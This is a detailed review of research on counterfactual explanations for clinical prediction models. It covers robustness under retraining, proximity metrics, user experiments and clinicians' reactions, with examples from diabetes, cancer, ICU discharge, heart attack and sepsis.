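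The method gives each feature one weight for the patient's willingness to change it and another for the physician's. In the test, the researchers chose the physician's weights themselves and drew the patient's at random. Features with higher weights changed more, so the software follows its settings, but the test did not measure the preferences of real patients or physicians.

The abstract reports "87.3% effectiveness in preventing hyperglycemia" against historical data. This figure is based on the recorded outcomes of the seven past meals most similar to each suggestion, and no one ate a changed meal or took a changed dose to test the suggestions.

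*LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* describes GlucoLens, which an overlapping team built. GlucoLens uses sensors and logs of food and work to predict high blood sugar after lunch in office workers without type 1 diabetes. The data cover ten adults and 159 lunches. DiCE generated the counterfactuals, which had a validity of 100% and changed two features on average.

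That 100% is not comparable with GlyTwin's 86%, because validity here measures only whether the model reversed its own prediction. The model was right about 79% of lunches when it had been trained on other lunches by the same person. For a person it had not been trained on, accuracy was 60%, rising to 69% after the researchers added artificial data and two of that person's lunches. So for a new patient, a suggestion counted as valid reverses a prediction that is wrong about a third of the time.

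For one lunch, the model suggested either eating 5 g of fiber instead of 1 g or walking for 39 minutes beforehand instead of 9. Each option changes a single feature. But in the trial that supplied the data, the researchers prompted people to move six more minutes per working hour, and at that rate the extra half hour of walking would take five working hours. The paper leaves clinical trials of such suggestions to future work.

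### Few changed features in breast cancer records

*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Isa, Boukari and Aliyu, 2026) presents a method that groups training patients by shared characteristics and uses the groups to decide which features to change. The method then restores the changed features to their original values one at a time, as long as the prediction stays reversed. On 60 test patients, it changed 2.37 features on average, compared with 11.87 for NICE, 55.68 for FACE and 61.62 for Wachter's method.

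Isa and colleagues argue that 2.37 changes suit the limits of clinical reasoning, and that the rival methods are "practically unusable" as decision aids. Their study involved no clinicians, and they list a study with clinicians as future work.

The comparison also favors their method. Their version of Wachter's formula uses squared distance, which spreads a change over many features, as it did for the blood pressure patient, and it changed nearly all of the model's 62 features. Their version of FACE returns the nearest real patient from the other class, without the path that FACE is designed to find. Much of their method's advantage comes from the step that restores original values, because without it the method changed 5.05 features. Other methods could add the same step.

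A bigger problem is that the model's inputs include the facts that define its labels. Every patient in this data set has invasive breast cancer, so the "benign" patients in the paper are those with lower-risk cancer. Isa and colleagues labeled a patient high-risk if the cancer was at stage III or IV, had reached the lymph nodes, had spread to other organs, or lacked three common receptors. Changing any one of these facts to its high-risk value makes the patient high-risk by definition, so it is not surprising that a few changes are enough to change the prediction.

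The 60 counterfactuals also go from lower-risk to higher-risk cancer. The listed inputs include tumor size, receptor status, features extracted from microscope images, and even whether the patient is still alive, but no treatments. Such a counterfactual might show a pathologist what the model associates with dangerous tumors, but it could not guide a change in treatment.

The review *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that changing a laboratory value while keeping an incompatible history or image can produce an example that is mathematically valid but clinically incoherent. Changing the tumor's stage but not the image features may cause the same problem, and the fewer features a method changes, the more likely such a mismatch becomes.

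### When the hospital retrains its model

Hospitals update their models as new data arrive, and retraining shifts the decision boundary slightly. The nearest counterfactual lies right at the old boundary, so a small shift can make it stop working. For the blood pressure patient, the nearest counterfactual was a 15 mg increase in drug A. If a retrained model gives him a starting score of 0.65 instead of 0.6, he needs a 16.25 mg increase. If retraining is as likely to raise his score as to lower it, the 15 mg increase fails about half the time.

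In her bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, Emekçi (2026) measured this on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. She trained five models to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The models had the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. For each of 50 patients, DiCE produced three counterfactuals per model, 750 in all.

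On average, a counterfactual reversed the prediction in 65% of the five models, including the one it came from. If we assume that each counterfactual worked in its own model, it worked on average in about 56% of the other four, not far above the half we would expect for points on the decision boundary. Only 27% of the counterfactuals worked in all five models.

The counterfactuals also differed between models in which features they changed. Emekçi scored each pair of counterfactuals by the number of features both changed, divided by the number either changed. If one counterfactual changes the length of stay and the number of drugs, and another changes only the number of drugs, the score is one half. The average score was 51%, and the median was one third.

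Agreement is higher for the direction and size of the changes, at 81% and 85%, but both measures tend to give high scores. The direction score is the share of counterfactuals that change a feature in the more common direction, so it cannot fall below 50%. The size score compares changes as shares of the feature's range. If one model's change is 5% of the range and another's is 20%, the size score is 85%, although the second change is four times as large.

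The test was otherwise fairly favorable. Emekçi used only patients who returned to hospital and whom all five models had flagged, and screened 121 of them to find 50 for whom every model could produce three counterfactuals. However, the prediction task was hard, and fewer than one in five patients flagged by the chosen type of model returned. Counterfactuals from a more accurate model might carry over better.

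The four features that could change were days in hospital, laboratory tests, procedures and number of drugs. Sicker patients tend to have more of all four, so a counterfactual with fewer drugs or tests probably describes a healthier patient. Reading it as advice to stop a drug would be risky, even if all five models agreed.

Other researchers have studied the same problem mathematically. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, attributes the fragility of standard counterfactuals to random variation in training, which can produce different models for the same task. One line of work on random forests treats a counterfactual's validity as a probability over possible retrainings, so that a user can ask for one that will remain valid in, say, 95% of them. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed paper on such guarantees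 from the 2025 KDD data mining conference.

Counterfactuals with these guarantees are usually farther from the original record. Robustness scores alone can also be misleading. In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026), the method with the best robustness score on breast cancer data was valid for only 79% of cases. The paper's own method scored somewhat worse on robustness but was valid for 97%.

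Counterfactuals for the same patient can differ between runs even when the model is unchanged. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, a peer-reviewed study of 615 people, DiCE searched for changes in blood markers that would turn a prediction of cirrhosis (severe liver scarring) into one of a healthy donor. One run raised the patient's albumin by 2.5 standard deviations and bilirubin by 2.2. Another run left both almost unchanged, and two of its four answers changed only other markers. The researcher could not fix the random seed in that version of the software, and so could not reproduce either run exactly.

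A liver specialist would find the first answer odd, because bilirubin normally rises as the liver fails. Feature attribution was more consistent in the same study, with the three tree-based models ranking the features in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.92 to 0.96). A clinician might therefore have more trust in a model's ranking of markers than in its estimates of how far they would have to change.

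### Step by step out of intensive care

A single large change is hard to judge and doesn't show the order of the steps. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) split the change into steps using LocalFACE, a successor to FACE.

LocalFACE starts at the patient and finds the most similar records (50 in the study). It scores each record by dividing its predicted probability of the desired outcome by one plus its distance. A record at distance 1 with a probability of 60% scores 0.30, higher than the 0.225 for a record at distance 3 with a probability of 90%. The search moves about halfway towards the highest-scoring record, adjusted for the direction of recent steps, and repeats until the prediction changes. The method then links real records between the start and the end, and picks the shortest route through areas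 where records are dense.

The LocalFACE paper applies the method to a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care, trained on records from Bristol and from MIMIC-III, a US database. The model's AUROC was 0.88, and LocalFACE found a path for all 2,806 test patients. The paper follows three of them in detail.

The model correctly predicted that one patient was not ready for discharge. The counterfactual path lowers the patient's temperature and bicarbonate and takes the patient off the ventilator. These changes would make sense in a recovering patient, but the model's inputs are mostly measurements of the body and include no information on drugs. A doctor can lower a temperature with paracetamol without treating the infection behind it, and the patient would then match one step on the path without being any closer to discharge.

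In another case, a consultant discharged a patient whom the model had classified as not ready, and the patient did well. The path to a "ready" classification shortens the time the patient has already stayed, which is impossible, and at the sixth step it briefly puts the patient back on a breathing tube. Small and colleagues suggest that such a path might prompt the clinician to reconsider. But a doctor who followed the explanation in this case would have kept a patient in intensive care who could safely leave.

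The third patient was the reverse case, in which the model predicted that the patient was ready and the clinician disagreed. The path leads towards a prediction of unready, which it reaches only after many steps, when consciousness and potassium have fallen. Its length may be reassuring because it shows how far the patient is from the model's boundary, but the clinician may have had reasons that the model's data do not include.

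Small and colleagues argue that their paths depend less on the model than other counterfactuals do, and so should be more robust to changes in it. They trained the model on 100 splits of the data to measure its accuracy, but do not report how the paths differed between splits. They also leave testing the paths with intensive-care clinicians to future work.

### Letting the doctor choose what may change

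*Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes RIAS, which predicts death after a heart attack using data from a Korean registry of more than 15,000 patients. The doctor selects the treatments that may change, such as a drug prescribed at discharge, and can set limits on the dose. DiCE then searches only among those treatments, whereas in LocalFACE the algorithm decides which features to change.

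In one case, a 62-year-old man with a badly weakened heart went home without a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The model put his risk of dying within a year at 95%. The doctor allowed the search to add a beta-blocker, and it returned 4.59 mg of bisoprolol, which lowered the predicted risk to 38%.

The direction of the effect agrees with treatment guidelines, and Kim and colleagues take this as support for the system. But it is hard to believe that one daily tablet could cut a patient's risk by 57 percentage points. Confounding is a likely reason for the size of the effect. Doctors avoid giving beta-blockers to patients with shock or very low blood pressure, and patients who die in hospital don't receive discharge prescriptions. In the registry, 3% of patients died in hospital and 6% died within twelve months. If the second figure includes the first, as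 it appears to, half of these deaths happened before discharge. The model may have learned that patients without discharge drugs are more likely to die, without learning what the drugs do.

Pharmacies don't sell a 4.59 mg dose of bisoprolol. Doctors usually start patients with heart failure on 1.25 mg and raise the dose over several weeks, so the suggested change is too large a first step, even though it alters only one entry in the record.

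In the other case, a 69-year-old man had bled heavily, and the doctor asked whether adding clopidogrel, which prevents clots, would help. The predicted risk stayed at 95%. This too is weak evidence about the drug, because 97% of the registry's patients took clopidogrel or a similar drug and the model had few patients without one to learn from. RIAS also sorts its predictions into bins and replaces each with the death rate observed in its bin, so a small benefit could leave the patient in the same bin, with the same predicted risk.

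Of the systems in this section, RIAS comes closest to the way a doctor would put the question, but it shows how the model's output changes when an entry is changed, not the drug's causal effect. Cardiologists helped build RIAS, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly studied its effect on clinicians.

### Reading a proximity score

Proximity scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Arefeen and colleagues report a distance, so lower is better. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* puts a minus sign in front of the average distance, so higher is better. Isa and colleagues use

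proximity = 1 − distance / √(number of features)

With 62 features scaled from 0 to 1, changing one of them across its whole range gives a distance of 1 and a proximity of 0.87. One such feature is whether the cancer has spread to other organs. By this score, two patients who differ only in whether their cancer has spread are 87% similar, and they would be 93% similar if the model had 180 features.

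In the same study, NICE and the new method both scored 0.90, although NICE changed five times as many features. The score therefore did not reflect a difference that, according to the paper, is decisive for clinicians. DiCE scored slightly better, at 0.92, but reversed the prediction for only a third of the patients, and a failed search can stay very close to the original case by changing almost nothing.

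Proximity is still useful for comparing methods on the same data, model and formula, if the methods are about equally valid and are allowed to change the same features. It then shows which method adds less unnecessary change to the patient's values. A very large distance can also reveal a useless suggestion. In the hepatitis C study, one counterfactual raised albumin by 3.6 standard deviations, which no doctor could achieve with a prescription.

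A small distance is much weaker evidence that a clinician would agree. The unrestricted version of GlyTwin produced closer counterfactuals than the version that never delays insulin, and adding a single dose of bisoprolol was a small change to a record with dozens of entries. Whether a doctor would accept either depends on the risk of low blood sugar, the patient's blood pressure and why nobody prescribed the drug earlier, none of which these distance formulas include.

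Patient records could provide a better test because they often show what the doctor did next. Researchers could check how often doctors made the suggested change, or a similar one, for comparable patients, but none of these studies did. Small and colleagues plan a similar comparison, between their computed paths and the courses that real patients followed. Arefeen and colleagues plan to show GlyTwin's suggestions for recorded meals to endocrinologists and nurse practitioners before any patient tries them.

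## Experiments on whether people prefer the closest counterfactual

The tests on patient records assumed that people prefer smaller changes. Few researchers have checked this by showing counterfactuals to people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of the field in which fewer than a third of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% compared one method with another.

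Most of the participants in the experiments below were students or online workers. They fed imaginary aliens, corrected drawings, rated explanations, and made decisions about loans and internships. None of the tasks involved choosing a patient's treatment, so the results are only indirect evidence about clinicians.

### Learning what aliens eat

The clearest result in favour of closeness comes from a game in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), in which 100 online workers looked after a herd of ten aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a model multiplied the herd's size by a number between 0 and 2 depending on their choice. Players had to discover the rule themselves. More of plant 2 made the herd grow faster, but only if the player also gave one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four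 leaves of plant 5.

After every second round, the game showed players which choices would have worked better. Half of the players saw the closest counterfactual, the smallest change to their choice that gave a better result. The other half saw a "plausible" one, which had to be a combination from the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to help more, because typical examples should give players a more accurate picture of what the aliens eat.

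Instead, the closest group had larger herds at the end, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. This group had 40 players and the plausible group had 34, after the team excluded 26 for rushing, inattention or repetitive answers. The team compared the groups in all twelve rounds, and after a correction for that many comparisons, only the difference in round 12 is convincing, while the one in round 11 could easily be chance. Over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly. Each round multiplies the herd left by the round before, so the benefit of good choices builds up and is easiest to see at the end.

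"Plausible" also meant something weaker here than it does in medicine. Every meal in the game was possible, and the full data set contained every combination of leaves. The researchers trained the model on a sample that could include at most a third of these combinations, so that the two kinds of explanation would differ. A meal was implausible only because the sample did not include it. The experiment therefore compared nearer examples with farther ones, and provides little evidence about counterfactuals that are close but describe a patient who could not exist.

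The two groups rated the explanations almost equally helpful (3.70 and 3.64 on average). The closest group fed the aliens better, but it was no better at identifying which plants mattered. When Kuhl and colleagues asked, the closest group got 2.9 out of five right and the plausible group got 3.2, where guessing would give 2.5.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that typical examples don't help novices much because novices don't know which meals are typical, while a small change to their own choice is easy to understand. A near miss may also motivate people to do better. This fits the medical argument that a doctor who changes one thing at a time can trace its effect. But doctors are not novices, and in the game every leaf was equally easy to change and affected nothing else.

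### Choosing between two ways to get a loan

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested preference more directly. They showed 20 online workers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two sets of changes that would get the loan approved. One set was closer to the original application by ordinary distance, with each change divided by the feature's range. The other was closer after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change.

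The workers chose the option that was closest by the ordinary distance about 64% of the time, and the option that was closest by the weighted distance only 36% of the time. The 64% is more than the 50% expected from guessing, although Choudhury and colleagues present it as a failure of proximity. The researchers had misjudged which changes people find hard. For example, one worker preferred moving from the private sector to a government job over asking for a smaller loan.

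The team then interviewed 41 people twice, recruiting partly through student mailing lists at a US university. In the first interview, each person chose between two options in 25 scenarios, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how hard that person found it to change each feature. In the second, they offered 15 new choices between the ordinary closest option and the one that was closest when features were weighted by that person's estimates. People chose the weighted option 80% of the time, and only two of the 41 chose the ordinary one more often.

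This result partly reflects people's consistency, because the weights came from their own choices in similar scenarios. It still suggests that people want small changes if the scale reflects what is difficult for them. For the blood pressure patient whose ankles swell on drug A, a similar change of scale changed the closest counterfactual from drug A to drug B.

People also had limits. One would not consider raising a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments, and another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Choudhury and colleagues propose a model in which people first reject any option that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the closest remaining option by their own weights. It predicted 27 of the 32 choices in which both options were acceptable, although the team had developed the model on the same data. In the other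 337 of the 369 scenarios, at least one option exceeded a limit, so limits mattered more often than distance did. Contraindications work in much the same way in medicine, since a patient who should not take a drug at all should not take even a small dose.

In 2024, Tominaga and colleagues found no correlation between people's willingness to accept a suggestion and its proximity or sparsity. Choudhury and colleagues know of no other earlier test of this kind.

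### Corrections that people draw themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make their own counterfactuals, rather than react to ones made by software as in the experiments above. They trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, then gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and 50 digits that the network had misread. The students had to edit the images to help the network read them correctly. For example, a student might see a 5 that the network had read as a 3. The researchers asked half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. Four algorithms, including Wachter's, corrected the same images.

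The students changed the images significantly more than three of the algorithms, including Wachter's. Students who tried to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still more than these three algorithms. The comparison averaged the students' versions of each image, which can only make their edits look smaller, so averaging does not explain the gap.

The fourth algorithm, Revise, redraws the image with a generative model. Its changes were about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the measure. But in a test that repeatedly switches off random parts of the network, Revise's images got an average probability of only 0.33 for the correct digit, compared with 0.94 for the students' images and 0.62 for those from Wachter's method.

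In a pilot study, five people corrected 30 doodles of objects. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, the participants added rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. People apparently aimed for a clear example of the right class and did not stop just past the decision boundary. Lenatti and colleagues shrank their low-risk region with the same aim.

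The set-up probably also made the edits larger. A person drawing with a pen cannot make the faint changes to scattered pixels that an algorithm can. The tool, as described, let students draw, erase and start again, but did not show whether the prediction had changed. Without that feedback, students had to change more than necessary to be safe, and extra ink carried no penalty.

### Ratings against computed scores

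Proximity scores can stand in for human judgement only if people rate closer counterfactuals more highly. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* with 167 online participants and 85 counterfactuals. Thirty counterfactuals were about whether a mushroom is edible, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of them. For each, they saw the original case next to the altered one, with the changes highlighted, and answered five questions, such as whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings, which the team averaged into one quality score.

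Across all 85 counterfactuals, proximity, sparsity and four other computed metrics each had a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 with the quality score. Only the trust score had a stronger correlation, at 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The trust score is high when a counterfactual lies closer to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Given 85 counterfactuals and such small measured correlations, the true correlations for the other six metrics are unlikely to be much stronger than 0.3.

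But the pooled figure may hide opposite patterns. For mushrooms, several metrics, including proximity and sparsity, had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with some of the ratings, while for obesity the correlations were mostly positive. For heart disease, none was significant, but with only 25 counterfactuals a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so a moderate preference for small or large changes could have gone unnoticed.

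Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if a higher score means a better rating. Their scale ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and they do not mention reversing it. The averages suggest that they did not. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, so it is the best-rated quality on the scale as described. On a reversed scale it would be the worst, and people would have found highlighted changes in a table harder to understand than to believe. If the correlations used the same scores as the averages, people gave better ratings to mushroom explanations with larger changes.

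The trust score suggests the opposite. If the scale runs as described, the score's positive correlation would mean that people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals that fitted their new class better, which would be odd. The paper does not settle which way the scale runs, so the mushroom result should not count as evidence for or against proximity. The correlations in the pooled data are weak whichever way the scale runs.

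Combining metrics did not help much in predicting the ratings. The team tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, and linear models did worse than guessing the average rating. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best type of model explained 33% of the variation with its best combination but only 7% on average. The 33% is partly luck, because it is the best of 127 results.

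In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 participants rated counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and for seven qualities, including feasibility, trust and complexity. Complexity appeared to be independent of satisfaction, so more detailed explanations did not necessarily satisfy people less. This weakens the argument that people prefer explanations with few changes because they are simpler.

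### Following the nearest answer

A person may like an explanation and still get a poor result by following it. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked online workers to act as career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from 0 to 5 stars, and a formula decided who was accepted. The counsellor could choose up to four courses, each adding one star, for the student to take over three semesters. The student needed to be accepted as soon as possible to avoid the risk of being evicted and having to drop out. The formula did not account for this urgency or the course timetable.

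In one condition, the hiring manager's feedback was a counterfactual, the nearest CV that the formula would accept. In the other, it was a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the "reason codes" that lenders give for refusing credit. The courses in the counterfactual fitted into two semesters in some tasks but took three in others, where a different plan would have succeeded in two.

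The table shows the results of two of the experiments, which had 100 and 102 participants. The average numbers of semesters include only successful applications.

| Experiment and feedback | Accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nearest counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1: ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
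| 3: ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

When the timetable clashed, roughly nine in ten successful plans based on the nearest counterfactual took three semesters, compared with about half of those based on the list. Most counsellors given the counterfactual followed it, while those given the list more often noticed the timetable and moved on to the next skill. Yet 74% of participants in the first experiment said they preferred the counterfactual, often because it gave exact numbers.

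Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate. It also saved time when one of them fitted the timetable (2.13 semesters, against 2.34 with the list), but not when neither did. In another experiment, a bar chart showing how much each skill counted did no better than the list.

Upadhyay and colleagues did not vary how close the counterfactual was, so we cannot tell whether a more distant one would have misled people less. They found that the nearest counterfactual can draw attention away from facts the model leaves out. A doctor who read "15 mg more of drug A" and forgot about the patient's swollen ankles would make the same mistake as the counsellors.

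### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because some studies had people learn from counterfactuals and others had people judge them. In the alien game, closer counterfactuals improved the players' results but not their ratings. The counsellors preferred the kind of feedback that slowed their students down. A study that collected only ratings would have missed both effects, so the weak correlations that Liedeker and colleagues found do not contradict the game. In their review of earlier work, Delaney and colleagues cite the game as showing no evidence that people could tell the two kinds of counterfactual apart. That matches the survey at the end of the game, but players given closer counterfactuals did better with their herds.

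How hard it was to make a change also differed between the tasks. The students who corrected digits could draw as much as they liked, and made large edits. The loan applicants had to imagine earning more or borrowing less, and avoided the changes they found hardest. In treatment, a larger dose brings more side effects, but too small a dose leaves the illness uncontrolled. Neither experiment shows how clinicians weigh these two harms.

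People's knowledge of the subject also mattered. The players didn't know what aliens eat, so they could only start from their own last choice, while the students knew what a 5 looks like and drew one. Clinicians know what a patient with well-controlled blood pressure looks like, so they may behave more like the students and want a change larger than the minimum, as some did for the man with severe obesity in Lenatti and colleagues' survey.

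Lack of knowledge could also explain why the heart disease ratings showed no pattern. A layperson may not know whether a change in a clinical measurement is trivial or alarming, whereas a cardiologist would. Liedeker and colleagues leave open whether experts would give different ratings.

One experiment in Delaney and colleagues' review had a medical subject, though it tested understanding rather than preference. Van der Waa and colleagues used a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin. Participants predicted the right answer in new cases no better with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, and they followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

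Experts may react differently. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study of judges who assessed defendants' risk before trial. The judges at first misunderstood the counterfactual explanations, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise.

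## What clinicians say when shown counterfactual explanations

Clinicians rarely get to judge the explanations researchers design for them. *Clinicians' Voice* cites a review of 512 papers on explainable AI that found almost 60% included no evaluation and only 8% included a qualitative evaluation with experts in the field.

The four studies compared here showed counterfactual explanations to 28 clinicians in total. Lenatti and colleagues surveyed seven clinicians about targets for preventing diabetes, and Nagesh and colleagues asked three physicians about explanations of vasopressor decisions. Lee and Chew, in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, worked with seven therapists who assess stroke patients. *Clinicians' Voice* is based on interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians.

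| Study | Clinicians | What the model predicted | What the clinicians judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenatti and colleagues | 7 | risk of type 2 diabetes | whether the target values suited a patient |
| Nagesh and colleagues | 3 | the decision to give a vasopressor | how plausible and relevant the counterfactuals were |
| Lee and Chew | 7 | quality of an arm movement | the movement, with and without counterfactuals |
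| *Clinicians' Voice* | 11 | survival, in a toy example | three types of explanation |

Only the vasopressor model concerned a treatment, and the treatment was its output. None of the four studies asked clinicians to accept or refuse a small change to a patient's prescription, or set out to test the size of the change. Most of what we know about their views on size comes from passing remarks.

### Antibiotics for sepsis

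A doctor who admits a patient with sepsis has to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. KINBIOTICS, a project funded by the German Federal Ministry of Health from 2020 to 2024, aimed to build a system that recommends an antibiotic. Because the antibiotic is the system's output, a counterfactual explanation would describe a slightly different patient for whom the system would recommend another drug.

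A generative model, which learns to produce artificial patients who resemble real ones, can steer the search away from impossible patients, but it needs more records than most hospitals have. One part of the project therefore used federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model together by exchanging its fitted numbers without sharing patient records. *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* (2026), a paper on the project's statistical models, reports that one hospital had records of 2,986 sepsis infections from 2012 to 2023, only 1,194 of which had no gaps in the variables that the models used.

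Düvel and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, showed a pilot version of the system to 19 intensive-care physicians from three hospitals. The screen gave the patient's data and the recommended antibiotic, without a counterfactual explanation. Each physician reviewed the same five past cases, assessing one recommendation for the time of admission and another for two or three days later, when laboratory findings are usually available. The physicians agreed with 56 of 90 recommendations at the first point and 41 of 90 at the second. Agreement with individual recommendations ranged from 5% to 83%.

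The physicians' reasons indicate what a counterfactual explanation would have to mention. One physician would have found it difficult to start piperacillin/tazobactam, a broad-spectrum antibiotic combination, in a patient with completely normal procalcitonin, a blood marker that rises in bacterial infections. This reason is close to a counterfactual explanation that the drug would have been easier to accept if procalcitonin had been high.

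The models in the 2026 paper could not produce that explanation because procalcitonin was not among the 17 variables left after the team dropped those with 30% or more missing values. The physicians also considered the source of the infection one of the most important facts, but the hospital did not routinely record it, so a medical expert had to infer it from diagnosis codes. The records did not include travel history, earlier antibiotic prescriptions, or the patient's general condition, which the physicians put above any laboratory value when judging whether an antibiotic had worked.

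A search for counterfactual explanations can only change features that the model uses. In this case, the nearest counterfactual might be a slightly lower blood sugar, which few doctors would accept as a reason to change an antibiotic. The facts a doctor would cite cannot appear in the explanation, whichever distance measure the programmer chooses, because the model does not use them.

The models also learned what doctors had prescribed, which was not always what they should have prescribed. Of the 1,194 patients, 550 got piperacillin/tazobactam alone, and the pilot often recommended it. Some physicians objected strongly, and one said that using it against *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood would be "an absolute no-go". *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* reports that its models mostly predict weakly and follow prescribing habits rather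 than the best treatment. A counterfactual explanation of such a model shows what would have changed the habitual prescription, which does not help a doctor who thinks the habit is wrong.

Physicians on the project asked for models they could interpret. The 2026 paper describes this request as met because it uses standard classification methods, but these include random forests and neural networks, whose predictions a doctor cannot trace by hand. Counterfactual explanations could help explain these predictions if the models' inputs included what doctors look at.

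Sepsis treatment also conflicts with a general preference for small changes. The 2026 paper describes a "hard and early" strategy that starts with a broad antibiotic at an effective dose, because each hour without effective treatment lowers survival by 7.6% on average. Once the laboratory identifies the bacterium, the doctor is supposed to switch to a more targeted drug. If a patient is on piperacillin/tazobactam when the laboratory reports *Staphylococcus aureus*, the smallest change is to leave the prescription as it is, which the physician above called a no-go.

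The physicians Düvel and colleagues interviewed wanted the system to suggest amounts, durations and combinations of drugs, but the pilot only named the antibiotic. The physicians could object to the choice of drug, but they saw no changes in dose that they could judge too small or too large.

### A patient who could exist

In the vasopressor study, physicians judged counterfactual explanations of a treatment decision. Nagesh and colleagues consider three properties particularly meaningful in a clinic. The altered record should be physiologically plausible, relevant to the task, and close to the original. They think earlier methods failed mainly on plausibility.

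The records in this study are time series, such as blood pressure over several hours. A method that only minimises the total change can reverse a prediction by changing a few isolated readings, and a physician might mistake the result for a monitor fault. The new method uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild the record from them. Changing those numbers changes the whole rebuilt record, so the altered record can show blood pressure that is both lower and falling, which is how the physicians themselves explain a decision.

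The three physicians rated the new counterfactuals as twice as plausible and relevant as those from earlier methods. But physicians can rate one method twice as high as another without being convinced that the model's reason was a good one. And because the new method aims for all three properties at once, we cannot tell from the ratings whether the physicians would have minded a larger change if the patient still looked real.

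*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* tested several current methods and found their counterfactuals highly sensitive to random noise. Two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart usually differ a little, so a physician who asked for an explanation after each could get two different reasons for the same decision.

### Why this patient and not another

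Even a plausible counterfactual describes a different patient. One interviewee in *Clinicians' Voice* said that a doctor who looks at counterfactuals has stopped focusing on the current patient, and asked why, with endless other patients to compare, the doctor should look at that one.

The usual reason given for choosing a particular counterfactual is that it is the closest, but the paper notes that the distance function influences which one the search finds, and that mathematical closeness may differ from closeness in real situations. For the hypothetical blood pressure patient, the nearest plan depended on how much other patients' doses varied, and sometimes several plans tied. If a doctor asked why the software had chosen one of them, the explanation would be the spread of doses in some clinic's records or the order in which the program tried the options.

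*Clinicians' Voice* summarises an earlier interview study that found a similar doubt among ten clinicians familiar with AI-based tools. The clinicians considered explanations that show similar patients less helpful, because these depend on how similarity is defined, and patients who seem similar can have very different outcomes. They were discussing examples of other patients, not counterfactuals, but their objection applies to any explanation that relies on a measure of closeness.

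The 11 Dutch clinicians worked in fields from general practice to surgery and had two to 30 years of experience. Before the interview, each received an information sheet that explained one toy prediction in three ways: feature importance scores, a counterfactual, and a short set of weighted rules. The interviewer then went through the explanations and asked the clinicians what they thought of them.

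Most interviewees preferred the feature importance scores because they could take them in at a glance. Some distrusted the scores for the same reason, and one found it hard to believe that a complex decision could be so simple. Counterfactuals took longer to understand, but the interviewees thought they could provide more insight. One called them more "fluid" because they show the effect of a change.

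That interviewee also said that a useful system would show, before an operation, "what can go wrong and how can we prevent that". Counterfactual explanations seem to answer this question, but the interviewees' comments raised the problem that a change may alter the prediction without altering the patient's outcome. Clinicians who understand this are less likely to act on a change that affects only the prediction, though they may also lose interest in an explanation that cannot answer their question.

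Two of the eight clinicians who discussed their worries about AI feared that it would put distance between them and their patients. Patients with the same record may choose different treatments because of their wishes and beliefs, which one interviewee called "soft features". A penalty for each feature, like the one that moved the man with swollen ankles from drug A to drug B, could include such wishes, but only after someone had asked the patient about them.

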